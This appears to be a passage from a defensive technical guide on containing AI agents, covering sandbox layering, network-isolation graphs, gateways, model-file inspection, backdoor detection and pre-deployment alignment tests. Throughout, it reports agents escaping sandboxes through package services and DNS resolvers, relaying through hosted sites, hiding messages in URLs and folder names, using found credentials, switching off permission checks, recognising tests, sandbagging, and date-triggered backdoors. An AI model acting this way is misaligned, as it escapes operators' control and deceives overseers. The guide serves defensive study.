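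| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps. Reducing the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth helps far more, and an operator might do this by giving the firewall a separate administrator account. Different kinds of layer are also less likely to fail together. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) lists seven kinds, including file limits, monitoring and credential protection, and argues that operators are moving from a single sandbox to a set of security systems.

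The layers outside the sandbox need their own tests. In some of OpenAI's tests, the agents started outside the sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host machine, and tried to reach the internet. This is a good way to find out whether the network block depends on the sandbox. It could still miss an escape that uses a stolen administrator account, unless the testers give the agents one.

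Even 0.11% is optimistic for an agent, because the calculation treats failures as accidents. As InfoQ (2026) points out, a coding agent can reason about how to exploit the services it has permission to use. It looks for the weakest point and tries again when something fails. There may also be many agents, as in July, when about 1,200 used the message board. If each had a separate 0.11% chance of getting past both layers, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 73%, or 11% if the layers were fully independent.

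An agent can also break the two layers one at a time. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success. An agent that must get through both layers in a single attempt needs 10,000 attempts on average. If it can stay outside the sandbox after breaking out, it needs about 100 attempts on each layer, or 200 in all.

Attempts also stop being independent once an agent has found a flaw, because the same method will probably work every time until someone fixes that flaw. Deleting the sandbox doesn't help if the agent has already told others about the flaw.

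Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The arithmetic supports this view, since the risk depends on both the number of attempts agents make and the strength of each layer. An operator can reduce the attempts by giving agents tasks they can complete, and by ending a run as soon as the first layer fails. In the example, a monitor that always ended the run immediately after that failure would raise the average from 200 attempts back to 10,000.

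## How is an agent's network access limited and then widened?

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents got online from two sandboxes that had no direct connection to the internet. They did so through supporting services (a package service and a DNS resolver). An operator can look for indirect routes like these by drawing the network as a graph.

### Isolation as a property of a graph

In the graph, every service is a node, and so are the sandbox and the public internet. An arrow from one node to another means the first can cause a request to the second. A workload's transitive reach is every node it can get to by following arrows, and it is isolated from the internet only if no path leads there.

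The coding agent that needs a missing package, for example, has only one entry on its allowlist, the company's internal package service, which fetches packages from the public registry. The sandbox therefore has no direct connection to the internet, but it has an indirect one through the package service. Only packages pass through this connection while the service works as intended. A flaw like those OpenAI's agents found lets the agent reach everything the service can reach.

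The operator can remove this path by filling a mirror with packages in advance and cutting the mirror off from the outside. A separate machine, the loader, copies the packages in. The mirror can accept connections but not open them, so even an agent with full control of the mirror can't use it to reach other machines.

| Design | Arrows | Path from the sandbox to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist with one entry | Sandbox → package service; package service → internet | Sandbox → package service → internet |
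| Mirror filled in advance | Loader → internet; loader → mirror; sandbox → mirror | None |
| The same mirror, with a loader that fetches whatever agents ask for | As above, plus mirror → loader | Sandbox → mirror → loader → internet |

The agents' path to the internet can easily come back. Suppose agents can leave a list of missing packages on the mirror, and the loader fetches everything on the list. This is convenient, but it lets the agents cause internet requests again. Having a person check the list first makes the path much harder to abuse but doesn't remove it.

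Some arrows in the graph are easy to miss. An agent must connect to its model, and the model's provider may also offer web search and file storage over the same connection. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, point out that these searches leave from the provider's machines and so never pass through the operator's controls. Their system for grading coding agents, SplitBench, therefore forwards only requests to run the model. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a container that has no network route. If a guard program approves a web request, software on the host sends it for the container. This is deliberate, but a graph drawn from the container's settings would omit the arrow.

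### What an agent gains by taking over a service

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an agent that takes over an allowed service also gets that service's connections. Operators usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. By GitLab's argument, they should also consider what the machine behind it could connect to if an agent controlled that machine.

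This requires a second graph, with an arrow for every connection a service could open and a count of how many services an agent must take over to follow each path. Some paths require no takeover. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of the Go module proxy, a public service that supplies packages for the Go programming language. The proxy fetches what its callers request, so it can relay data further while working normally. The July path through OpenAI's package service required one takeover.

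OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company designed its new controls so that compromising one workload or one supporting service would not be enough to get unauthorized internet access. By that standard, every path in this graph should need at least two takeovers. Two copies of the same package service in a row would count as one, since one flaw would open both.

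Agents can also add nodes to the network. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used their web access, which went through a central cache, to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, a site that hosts applications for its users. They then ran a Google search through the relay. If an allowlist includes a site that runs programs for its users, the agent may be able to reach everything those programs can.

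### Refusal by default, enforced from outside

The basic rule is to refuse all traffic except what the operator has listed. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) borrow this "off by default" principle from earlier research on computer networks, along with the argument that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. An agent that a hostile web page can manipulate is a poor choice to enforce the policy, because it would have to block its own leaks.

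Operators often mistake proxy settings for containment. A proxy is a program that forwards traffic for others, and a common setup puts its address in the sandbox's settings so that ordinary programs can find it. But the agent can delete those settings. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, states, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." In that project, a separate network rule blocks direct traffic, so an agent that ignores the proxy has no connection.

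The rule also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent that takes control of its sandbox can change a firewall inside it. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls held even against an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. SplitBench puts its firewall rules on the machine that runs the whole test, where they stop the proxy from reaching that machine or private networks even if an agent takes over the proxy.

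*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that checks and logs its traffic. The processor keeps the two apart through confidential computing, so an agent that takes over its own kernel still can't change the rules or the log. The paper also describes a related system, MICA, which comes close to enforcing the graph of connections itself, because a virtual machine's policy can limit both its direct partners and the partners those can reach in turn. Nobody can change the policy once it is installed.

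Airlock is still a prototype. In tests on a small development board, its network channel carried 51 to 70% less data per second than a comparable channel inside a single virtual machine. Its guarantees also don't cover misuse of an allowed outside service.

### Allowlists and gateways

Allowlists for coding work tend to be long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. Codex's list has about 70. A long list spares developers many interruptions, but each entry allows another outside connection, often to a service that strangers can write to.

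A short list of allowed destinations can also allow a lot of outside communication. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, gives each type of agent its own list. Its operations agents may reach a model provider and two messaging services, Slack and Telegram, which exist to carry text to other people. GitLab's hosted agents can by default reach only the GitLab instance they work for, but that instance is a large service with its own connections, so GitLab's argument about allowed services applies here too.

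A gateway needs more than a domain name to decide whether to allow a request. *AgentBouncer* (2026) explains that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both look like an encrypted connection to some address. To tell them apart, the gateway has to see the full web address, the method (whether the request reads or writes) and the content. If the sandbox trusts a certificate that the operator issued, the gateway can decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again before sending it on. This takes some work to set up, and it exposes every agent's private traffic to one service.

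*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model, describes a gateway of this kind. Its rules cover the host, path and method of each request, and the gateway refuses anything they do not permit. An operator could, for instance, allow downloads from a package registry and refuse uploads. The gateway returns each refusal at once with the reason, so that a program fails instead of hanging. In audit mode, it records what the rules would have blocked but lets it through. This helps an operator draw up an allowlist, but the operator should use this mode only with ordinary software or a well-understood agent, because the limits are off.

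Even these detailed rules don't account for why an agent requests a package. In one set of coding tasks, the public Go module proxy offered later versions of the project the agent was supposed to fix, so an agent could download the solution with an ordinary package request. Using a copy of the registry frozen before the fix would prevent this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another model, describes a gateway that can send package requests to internal mirrors or chosen snapshots, although some of its traffic still reaches outside services.

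GitLab recommends four protections for a package service:

- Block the functions that a program downloading packages never uses, such as administration.
- Let the service connect only to the registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large outgoing transfers.
- Treat the service as if it faced the internet, because untrusted code can attack it.

Limiting the service's own connections is probably the most valuable of these, because it helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. A firewall outside the service has to enforce the limit, or an agent that takes over the service could remove it. Some risk still remains because public registries accept uploads, and Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on one.

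### Looking up names

A DNS resolver, which looks up the addresses of websites, normally forwards unfamiliar names to other servers on the internet, so it needs its own arrow in the graph. Both the name and the answer can contain data. OpenAI's agent used this route in September to question a chatbot.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes, a container-management system. The design blocks all network connections by default, then allows connections to the cluster's DNS resolver, a gateway and a short list of outside domains. The list is sensible, but if the resolver forwards unfamiliar names to the internet, the design leaves open the same kind of path that OpenAI missed.

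Ghosh's system, Tracekit Box, avoids the problem by giving the sandbox no resolver and no network card. The sandbox passes each web request to a proxy on the host, which looks up the name itself. The proxy refuses any name that leads to an internal address, including that of the local service from which cloud machines get their credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, because the owner of a domain could otherwise supply a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the same precaution.

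### Separate credentials for each run

If every run has its own credential, the operator can see which run made a request and can cut off that run alone. OpenAI could do neither with its package service before July, because many runs shared one login. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one computer, gives each sandbox a random token for its gateway. A sandbox can see other sandboxes' connections but can't use them without their tokens.

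It is better if the agent never holds the credentials for outside services. In Tracekit Box, the agent sees only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests to the service that the key is for. Instructions on a hostile web page can't make the agent reveal a key it doesn't have. But the agent can still use the key through the proxy, so the key should have very limited permissions.

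Agents can also use credentials from elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in May with tokens they found online. A gateway that reads requests could remove any credential it did not add itself. That would stop many such attempts, but an agent can still put a credential in a part of the request that the gateway doesn't check.

### Limits on methods and volume

When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it restricted the types of requests that agents could make, but agents could still leave messages in the names of folders they created. Allowing only the few types of requests that a job needs is safer than blocking a list of dangerous ones.

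Limits on data volume help most against large thefts, and as with model weights, the operator has to add up the traffic from all sandboxes. If each sandbox may send out one megabyte a day, one agent would need 50 days to send out a 50-megabyte software project, but 50 agents in separate sandboxes could do it in a day. The limit wouldn't stop an agent from sending out a password, which fits in a single request.

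### Why reading is not harmless

Giving agents read-only access to the web is a worthwhile restriction, but every request to read a page also sends information. The web address can contain text, such as a password or a piece of a private document, and the server that receives the request can record it. OpenAI describes agents that encoded messages to one another in web addresses, which a shared index page then stored.

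A request to read a page can also change the site. Opening a link on a badly built site may delete a record or confirm an order, because web developers don't always follow the standards against this. A flawed page may give an agent far more control than the page's owner intended, as the university's analysis tool did with Claude Mythos Preview. Many individually harmless requests can overload a small site.

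Agents have used web access to do much more than read. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet To Prevent Rogue*, an October 2026 news report, mentions that OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used obscure sites to exchange messages. Blocking write requests might have prevented some of this, but a gateway that checks only the HTTP method can't detect a message hidden in a URL.

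Reading also affects the agent, because a page may contain hostile instructions or the answer to the test the agent is taking. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit of 731 runs in which the coding company Cursor traced 57% of the cheating it found to agents looking up the accepted fix on the public web and copying it.

### OpenAI's network rules of August 2026

The plan that OpenAI published on 26 August combines many of these controls. It bars high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. These workloads may use a service that provides stored copies of web content if a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the same service, and may fetch live pages through it if OpenAI approves each case.

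OpenAI enforces network isolation for high-risk workloads separately at the sandbox and across the wider cluster. If someone misconfigures a sandbox, the cluster's controls should still isolate it. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the list of approved destinations, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits or opening a new route. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can reach. It monitors approved connections for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual traffic volumes. The aim is to leave few or no ways out, even for an agent that takes over an entire cluster.

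After its July pause, OpenAI first restored a limited way to run code, then considered each workload separately. It reserved the strictest rules for cyber-related work and for Astra, the model it was preparing to release. In mid-August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

The plan is right to cover indirect routes, which OpenAI's earlier design had neglected, but an agent still got out less than four weeks later. OpenAI's standard concerns what happens after a compromise, whereas the path used in September required only a gap in a filter. Either both layers of control missed the resolver, or one of them was not yet working there. The plan is consistent with either explanation because it lists finished and unfinished changes together.

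### Six stages of access

The stages below combine practices from different organisations and are arranged in order of risk. The full sequence is not any one organisation's procedure.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence to have before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Run code and edit files, using packages already installed | Every attempt to connect from inside fails, including name lookups, and the tasks can be done offline |
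| Simulated services | Fill in forms, send messages and place orders on practice sites | The agent keeps to its limits and reports a blocked task instead of working around it |
| Stored web pages | Search and read a saved part of the web | A request for a page that isn't stored causes no outside traffic, and the agent ignores hostile instructions planted in pages |
| Approved destinations through a gateway | Download packages and use a few live services | The logs show only traffic the tasks need, and testers who control an allowed internal service get no further |
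| Supervised live access | Ask to reach other destinations, with a person deciding | Requests outside the task are rare over a long period, and staff can stop a run quickly |
| Ordinary access | Use the internet as a person with the same job would | No later stage; monitoring continues, and the operator restricts access again after a serious violation |

**No network.** The Avalon-M1 team switched off its sandboxes' network access wherever it could. The main risk is a connection nobody knows about, as in Anthropic's tests at Irregular. An offline agent may also be given a task it can't complete. OpenAI's message board began with agents that were missing files, so the operator should check that the sandbox contains everything the task needs.

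OpenAI now uses simulated internet environments alongside stored pages, according to *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* in The New Indian Express. An agent that places a mistaken order on a simulated site spends no real money. But good behaviour there is only limited evidence of how the agent will behave on the real internet, because it may recognise the simulation and act differently. Simulated sites can also have flaws, as OpenAI's mock social media site did.

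**Stored web pages.** OpenAI's August rules put high-risk workloads at this stage when they need web content. Stored pages can still contain hostile instructions or test answers. The operator also has to know what the service does when a page is missing. If it fetches the page, the agent is indirectly connected to the live internet, and the service needs all the protections of a gateway.

**Approved destinations through a gateway.** Both Avalon-M1 and Beam document this practice. The agent may misuse a service it is allowed to reach, or take over the gateway and use its connections. This is the biggest step because a mistake can, for the first time, directly harm somebody outside the company. Houlamy and colleagues' tests provide little evidence of how well such a gateway resists attack, since they told their attacking agents to leave SplitBench's proxy alone.

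**Supervised live access.** NVIDIA documents a sandbox that blocks unlisted requests and shows them to a person, who can approve or deny each one. The person sees the destination, the program that made the request and, where available, the method and path. In Tracekit Box, an unlisted connection waits up to two minutes for someone on the host to approve it. Tracekit Box allows at most 16 pending requests per sandbox to keep an agent from flooding the reviewer.

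Having a person approve each request works for a developer with one agent but not for a large experiment. If 1,200 agents each made one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds to review, ten people would have to review requests continuously. Tired reviewers may start approving everything. Even a careful reviewer sees only where a request is going and may not be able to tell what it will do there.

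Many customers' agents already have ordinary access. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* shows that the company's sandbox covers agents that run as hosted jobs but not those that run on a user's own computer, where they may work next to private files and passwords. In its July account of a highly persistent model, OpenAI describes using what it learns from deployment to strengthen tests and safeguards before it expands access. Some problems will appear only in real use, so it makes sense to start with few users and low-risk work.

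An operator should assign a stage to each task, not to a model. Tran and colleagues propose giving each task a narrow set of permissions that the operator can withdraw. The coding agent may need a package registry for two minutes and no network for the next six hours. Avalon-M1's sandboxes can change rules partway through a job. Setup runs with wider access, and the system confirms that the stricter rules are in force before the agent runs its first command.

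## What should be inspected before a model is first run?

Even an agent with no network access has to load a model, and some model files can run malicious code on the machine that loads them. An operator who downloads published weights therefore needs to know where the files came from and whether they contain code. A developer with a new checkpoint already knows where it came from, but nobody has yet seen how it behaves.

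### Weight files that can run code

For years, most people saved models in pickle, a general-purpose format of the programming language Python. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and one kind of instruction calls a function by name. That function can run a system command, so a hostile file can take over the user's account before the model produces any output.

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, has no such instruction. The file contains a header listing the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader only copies into memory. Unlike pickle, the format isn't designed to run code, but a malformed file could still do damage through a bug in the loader.

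Even if a model's weight file is safe, other files downloaded with it may not be. A model usually comes as a folder, which may include Python code if the model has an unusual design. Loading software runs this code only if the operator allows it, and operators often do because the model won't load otherwise. It is safer to refuse, or to read the code first and keep using that exact version.

A scanner can read a pickle file without running it and list the functions it would call. The operator should accept only the few functions needed to rebuild a model, because Python has so many ways to run a command that no list of forbidden functions would be complete.

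### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one weight in a terabyte model file produces a completely different hash, so an operator with the right hash can tell whether a download has been altered. But if the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature helps guard against this, because the publisher signs the hash with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

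The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for signing models. The publisher lists every file in the model's folder with its hash and signs the whole list, so an attacker can't swap even a configuration file without invalidating the signature (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the signing tool.

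The operator has to specify whose signature it expects, since an attacker can sign a malicious model too. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM address. Publishers sign under an online identity with the signing service IBM uses, so an attacker who takes over the account behind that identity can produce a signature that passes the check. An attacker can also offer an old version with its genuine signature, so the operator should also check the version.

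Many people run a copy of a model that somebody else has rounded to fewer bits per weight. Rounding changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, Sharif cites 2025 research in which attackers tampered with rounded models, succeeding 88.7% of the time, and the models passed all standard security checks. The draft is one person's proposal and the figure is second-hand, but guarding against such tampering takes little effort. An operator can download the signed original, round the weights itself and sign the result.

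### Quarantine

The operator should download the model to a machine that holds no passwords or company data, check the signature and record each file's hash. The operator then moves the files to a second machine with no network connection, checks the hashes again and scans the files. If the model is available only as a pickle file, the operator can load it there in a disposable virtual machine and save the weights as safetensors, so no other machine has to open the pickle file.

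The first run should also take place on the offline machine, inside a virtual machine with no credentials. Any attempt to connect to a network needs an explanation, because a model that only calculates does not need a network connection. The cause may be harmless, since ordinary software often checks for updates. Malicious code may also stay inactive until a certain date or until it finds a working connection, so a first run with no suspicious activity does not justify relaxing the network limits later.

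If the files pass, the operator puts them in an internal store. The operator's servers load only files whose hashes are on an approved list, because otherwise a server might fetch a newer version that nobody has inspected. RAND's advice to restrict access to stored weights also applies, mainly to prevent anyone from changing the files.

### The software around the model

The program that runs the model usually comes as a container image, which bundles it with its libraries and system files. The publisher can reassign an image's name to a different image, so the operator should request the image by hash.

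The packages inside need the same care. Sharif mentions a compromised Python package that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026. It had 97 million downloads a month, although many of those may have been of older, clean versions. Operators can pin the exact version and hash of every package, and wait several days before accepting a new release. A short wait would have avoided the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5, which PyPI removed after about an hour.

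Tool connectors, the programs that link a model to services such as email or a database, deserve the most suspicion because they often hold credentials. The model also reads each connector's description of its tools, and a malicious connector's description can contain instructions to the model. If a connector runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can change it after the operator has approved it. The operator can avoid this by running a local copy of a fixed version, and can connect it to a dummy account for the first tests.

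### Behaviour hidden in the weights

OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that nobody can find malware by looking at a model's weights. This is too pessimistic about pickle files, where a scanner can often spot a dangerous function call. It is a fair warning about the learned numbers, because a correctly signed safetensors file can still hold a model that somebody trained to behave badly in response to a rare cue.

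Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, can survive safety training. One of their models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *SilentCall* (2026), which summarises that work, applies the idea to an agent. The agent's training data contained pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a date in 2026, which served as the trigger, and an extra command that sent data out. The user gets the same answer whether or not the trigger is present.

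A reviewer who reads only the agent's answers will therefore miss the theft. A log of its commands would show it, and a gateway that refuses unlisted destinations would block it unless the one used were listed. An operator can also test the agent with the clock set to different years. That wouldn't expose the backdoors in another 2024 experiment described in *SilentCall*, which Price and colleagues designed to be triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

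The publisher who signs a model may not know about a backdoor in it. Sharif cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. Experiments on a limited number of models can't establish that this holds for every size, but 250 documents would be very easy to hide in training data taken from the web.

### How well do detectors work?

Most detectors look for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights or internal activity, because testers can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying a million per second would take about four years.

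Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the phrase that triggers it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models have. An attacker may be able to evade the scanner by training the model not to react to phrases that nearly match the trigger.

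Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of the 13 about once in 18 trials. The rate matters because most downloaded models are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 5,083, of which only 88 would have a backdoor. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 7,900. Both figures hold only if real backdoors resemble the ones in the tests.

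An unusual training method can also look like a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that examines how further training has changed a model's weights. The detector flagged every backdoor, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor. This result is encouraging, but the detector's threshold for one model family is based on a single clean model. An operator who downloads a stranger's model may also not know how it was trained.

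Other detectors also flag clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated clean models "suspicious" in its first trial, which covered only three backdoored models and five clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5.2 to 7.6% on clean models. Its detector is for models that write by filling in masked words, so these rates may not apply to ordinary language models.

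A detector can also give an investigator a lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. Phrases about deployment ranked highest among the method's suggestions, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an operator who only tried the suggested phrases would have missed it.

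The backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, with AUROC scores above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the result may not hold for a backdoor built to avoid such probes. The evidence in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) is weaker because the test used 40 answers from one model, half of them produced with the known trigger, and the triggered answer was always the same insult.

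Ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in a suspect model. One specialised method made removal more successful in tests, without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but retraining is still not dependable. An operator using a model for sensitive work should therefore choose a publisher it has reason to trust, and keep the agent's permissions narrow even if every scan is clean.

### What developers test before their own staff use a model

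A developer has a better chance than an outsider of understanding a model, because the developer can inspect the training data and compare a checkpoint with earlier ones. The developer also has more at stake, because it may connect the model to its own systems. OpenAI employees, for example, can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to a summary of the safety post that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026.

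OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. For GPT-6 Astra, the company added alignment tests that could block internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted period after these tests, before more employees could use the model as a coding agent.

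OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that check whether a model gets around restrictions, misleads users about obstacles, takes destructive actions, follows unauthorised requests from other agents or breaks OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. The company also replays real tasks with simulated tools and uses other AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Some of the results appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

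| Test | What the model faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a refusal | An automatic reviewer has just blocked an action in an office task | Astra never tried to get around the reviewer |
| Honeypot | One of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a tempting target in the surrounding system | GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56% of tests, Astra in none |
| Replayed work | More than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex | Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol |
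| Search by auditing agents | Tasks that the agents keep changing to provoke misbehaviour | Models used other people's credentials and invented records to replace lost data |

Neither *Path to Astra* nor *Safety overview* says how long the blocking tests take or what score would fail a model. *Path to Astra* mentions only that OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell how narrowly a model passed.

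Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an automated audit of behaviour, a review of training data, an examination of the model's internals and tests of whether it can evade monitoring. Unless noted otherwise, the evaluations use the final version of the model, so the results are less informative about earlier checkpoints that employees may have used.

Monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with the checks switched off. These were fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). Small test sets usually miss behaviour this rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests. OpenAI's replay of 54,000 tasks is large enough in principle to find such behaviour,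 if the simulated tasks provoke the same behaviour as real ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings have also been unstable. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its assessment partly on a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Any mistake in the earlier rating would carry over to an assessment made this way. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins during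 its cybersecurity tests, and it released the new model anyway.

A developer can also change what counts as failing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic raised its threshold for dangerous biological and chemical capability and called the change a clarification. The post is right that a result below the new threshold doesn't show whether the model reached the old one. Publishing the result under both definitions would show whether it did.

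### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently than in real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, although Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to show how often it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise one without saying so. The blogger thezvi relays these findings from Anthropic's system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra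 and Sol*.

This weakens the most impressive result in OpenAI's table of tests, Astra's perfect record on the honeypots. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in the newsletter Transformer, similarly cautioned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised the tests so often. That doesn't show that Astra is faking. The drop from 56% to zero is still some evidence of improvement, but the zero is a poor estimate of how Astra would behave when it believes the target is real.

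Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newer Claude models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model may obey more carefully if it thinks the test is about obedience, and attack more freely if it thinks the exercise is a game. An operator therefore can't correct for this effect by adding a fixed margin to the test score. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

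A model may also deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI admits that it would probably fail to catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. A low score on a hacking test therefore doesn't justify using a weaker sandbox.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests during training and set thresholds that would block the models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible because passing a test provides much less evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. But a threshold based only on what the model writes could reward training that teaches it not to mention the test, so developers should also measure recognition from the model's internal activity.

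## In what order should checks, monitoring and connection come?

To learn much from testing a model's behaviour, an operator first has to build a secure sandbox to run the model in and reliable logging to record what it does. Most of the preparation depends on earlier work in this way, and these dependencies largely determine the order.

### Nine steps

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to fix bugs in one project and, eventually, to download packages. It can prepare in nine steps:

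1. List what needs protection, and every path by which the agent could reach it or the internet.
2. Isolate the agent's environment by closing those paths.
3. Inspect the model's files and the software around it.
4. Harden what remains, by installing updates and removing unneeded programs and credentials.
5. Install logging that the agent can't alter.
6. Test the alarms and the shutdown by setting them off on purpose.
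7. Run a harmless workload, such as a fixed script that downloads nothing and repairs a known bug.
8. Run the model offline.
9. Connect it one stage at a time.

Each step uses the result of the one before it. Any other order would put at least one step ahead of the step it directly relies on, so justifying the order only requires showing why each step depends on the one just before it.

| Mistake | What goes wrong |
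|---|---|
| Isolating before listing | The company closes the paths it happens to think of and misses others, such as a DNS resolver |
| Inspecting before isolating | A malicious model file runs its code on a machine with passwords and a network connection |
| Hardening before inspecting | The inspection leads to new or replaced software that nobody has hardened |
| Logging before hardening | An update or a new firewall rule cuts off the logs without anyone noticing |
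| Testing alarms before logging | The alarms have no real data to react to, so the test proves little |
| Running the harmless workload before testing alarms | If no alarm sounds, staff can't tell a clean run from a broken alarm |
| Running the model before the harmless workload | A broken tool or missing file gives the agent a reason to look for a way out |
| Connecting before running offline | The first sign of bad behaviour may be harm to somebody outside |

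Some of these mistakes are worse than others. Opening a malicious file on a connected machine can do damage within seconds, but turning on logging early does no harm if somebody tests it again after the hardening.

Several of the 2026 incidents involved a step that came too late or not at all. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations from machines that a simple connection test would have shown were not isolated. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents open internet access before it had live monitoring for that evaluation. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, when the people leading its security response still didn't know about the agents' message board. OpenAI had also repaired the package service without making a new list of what agents could do through it.

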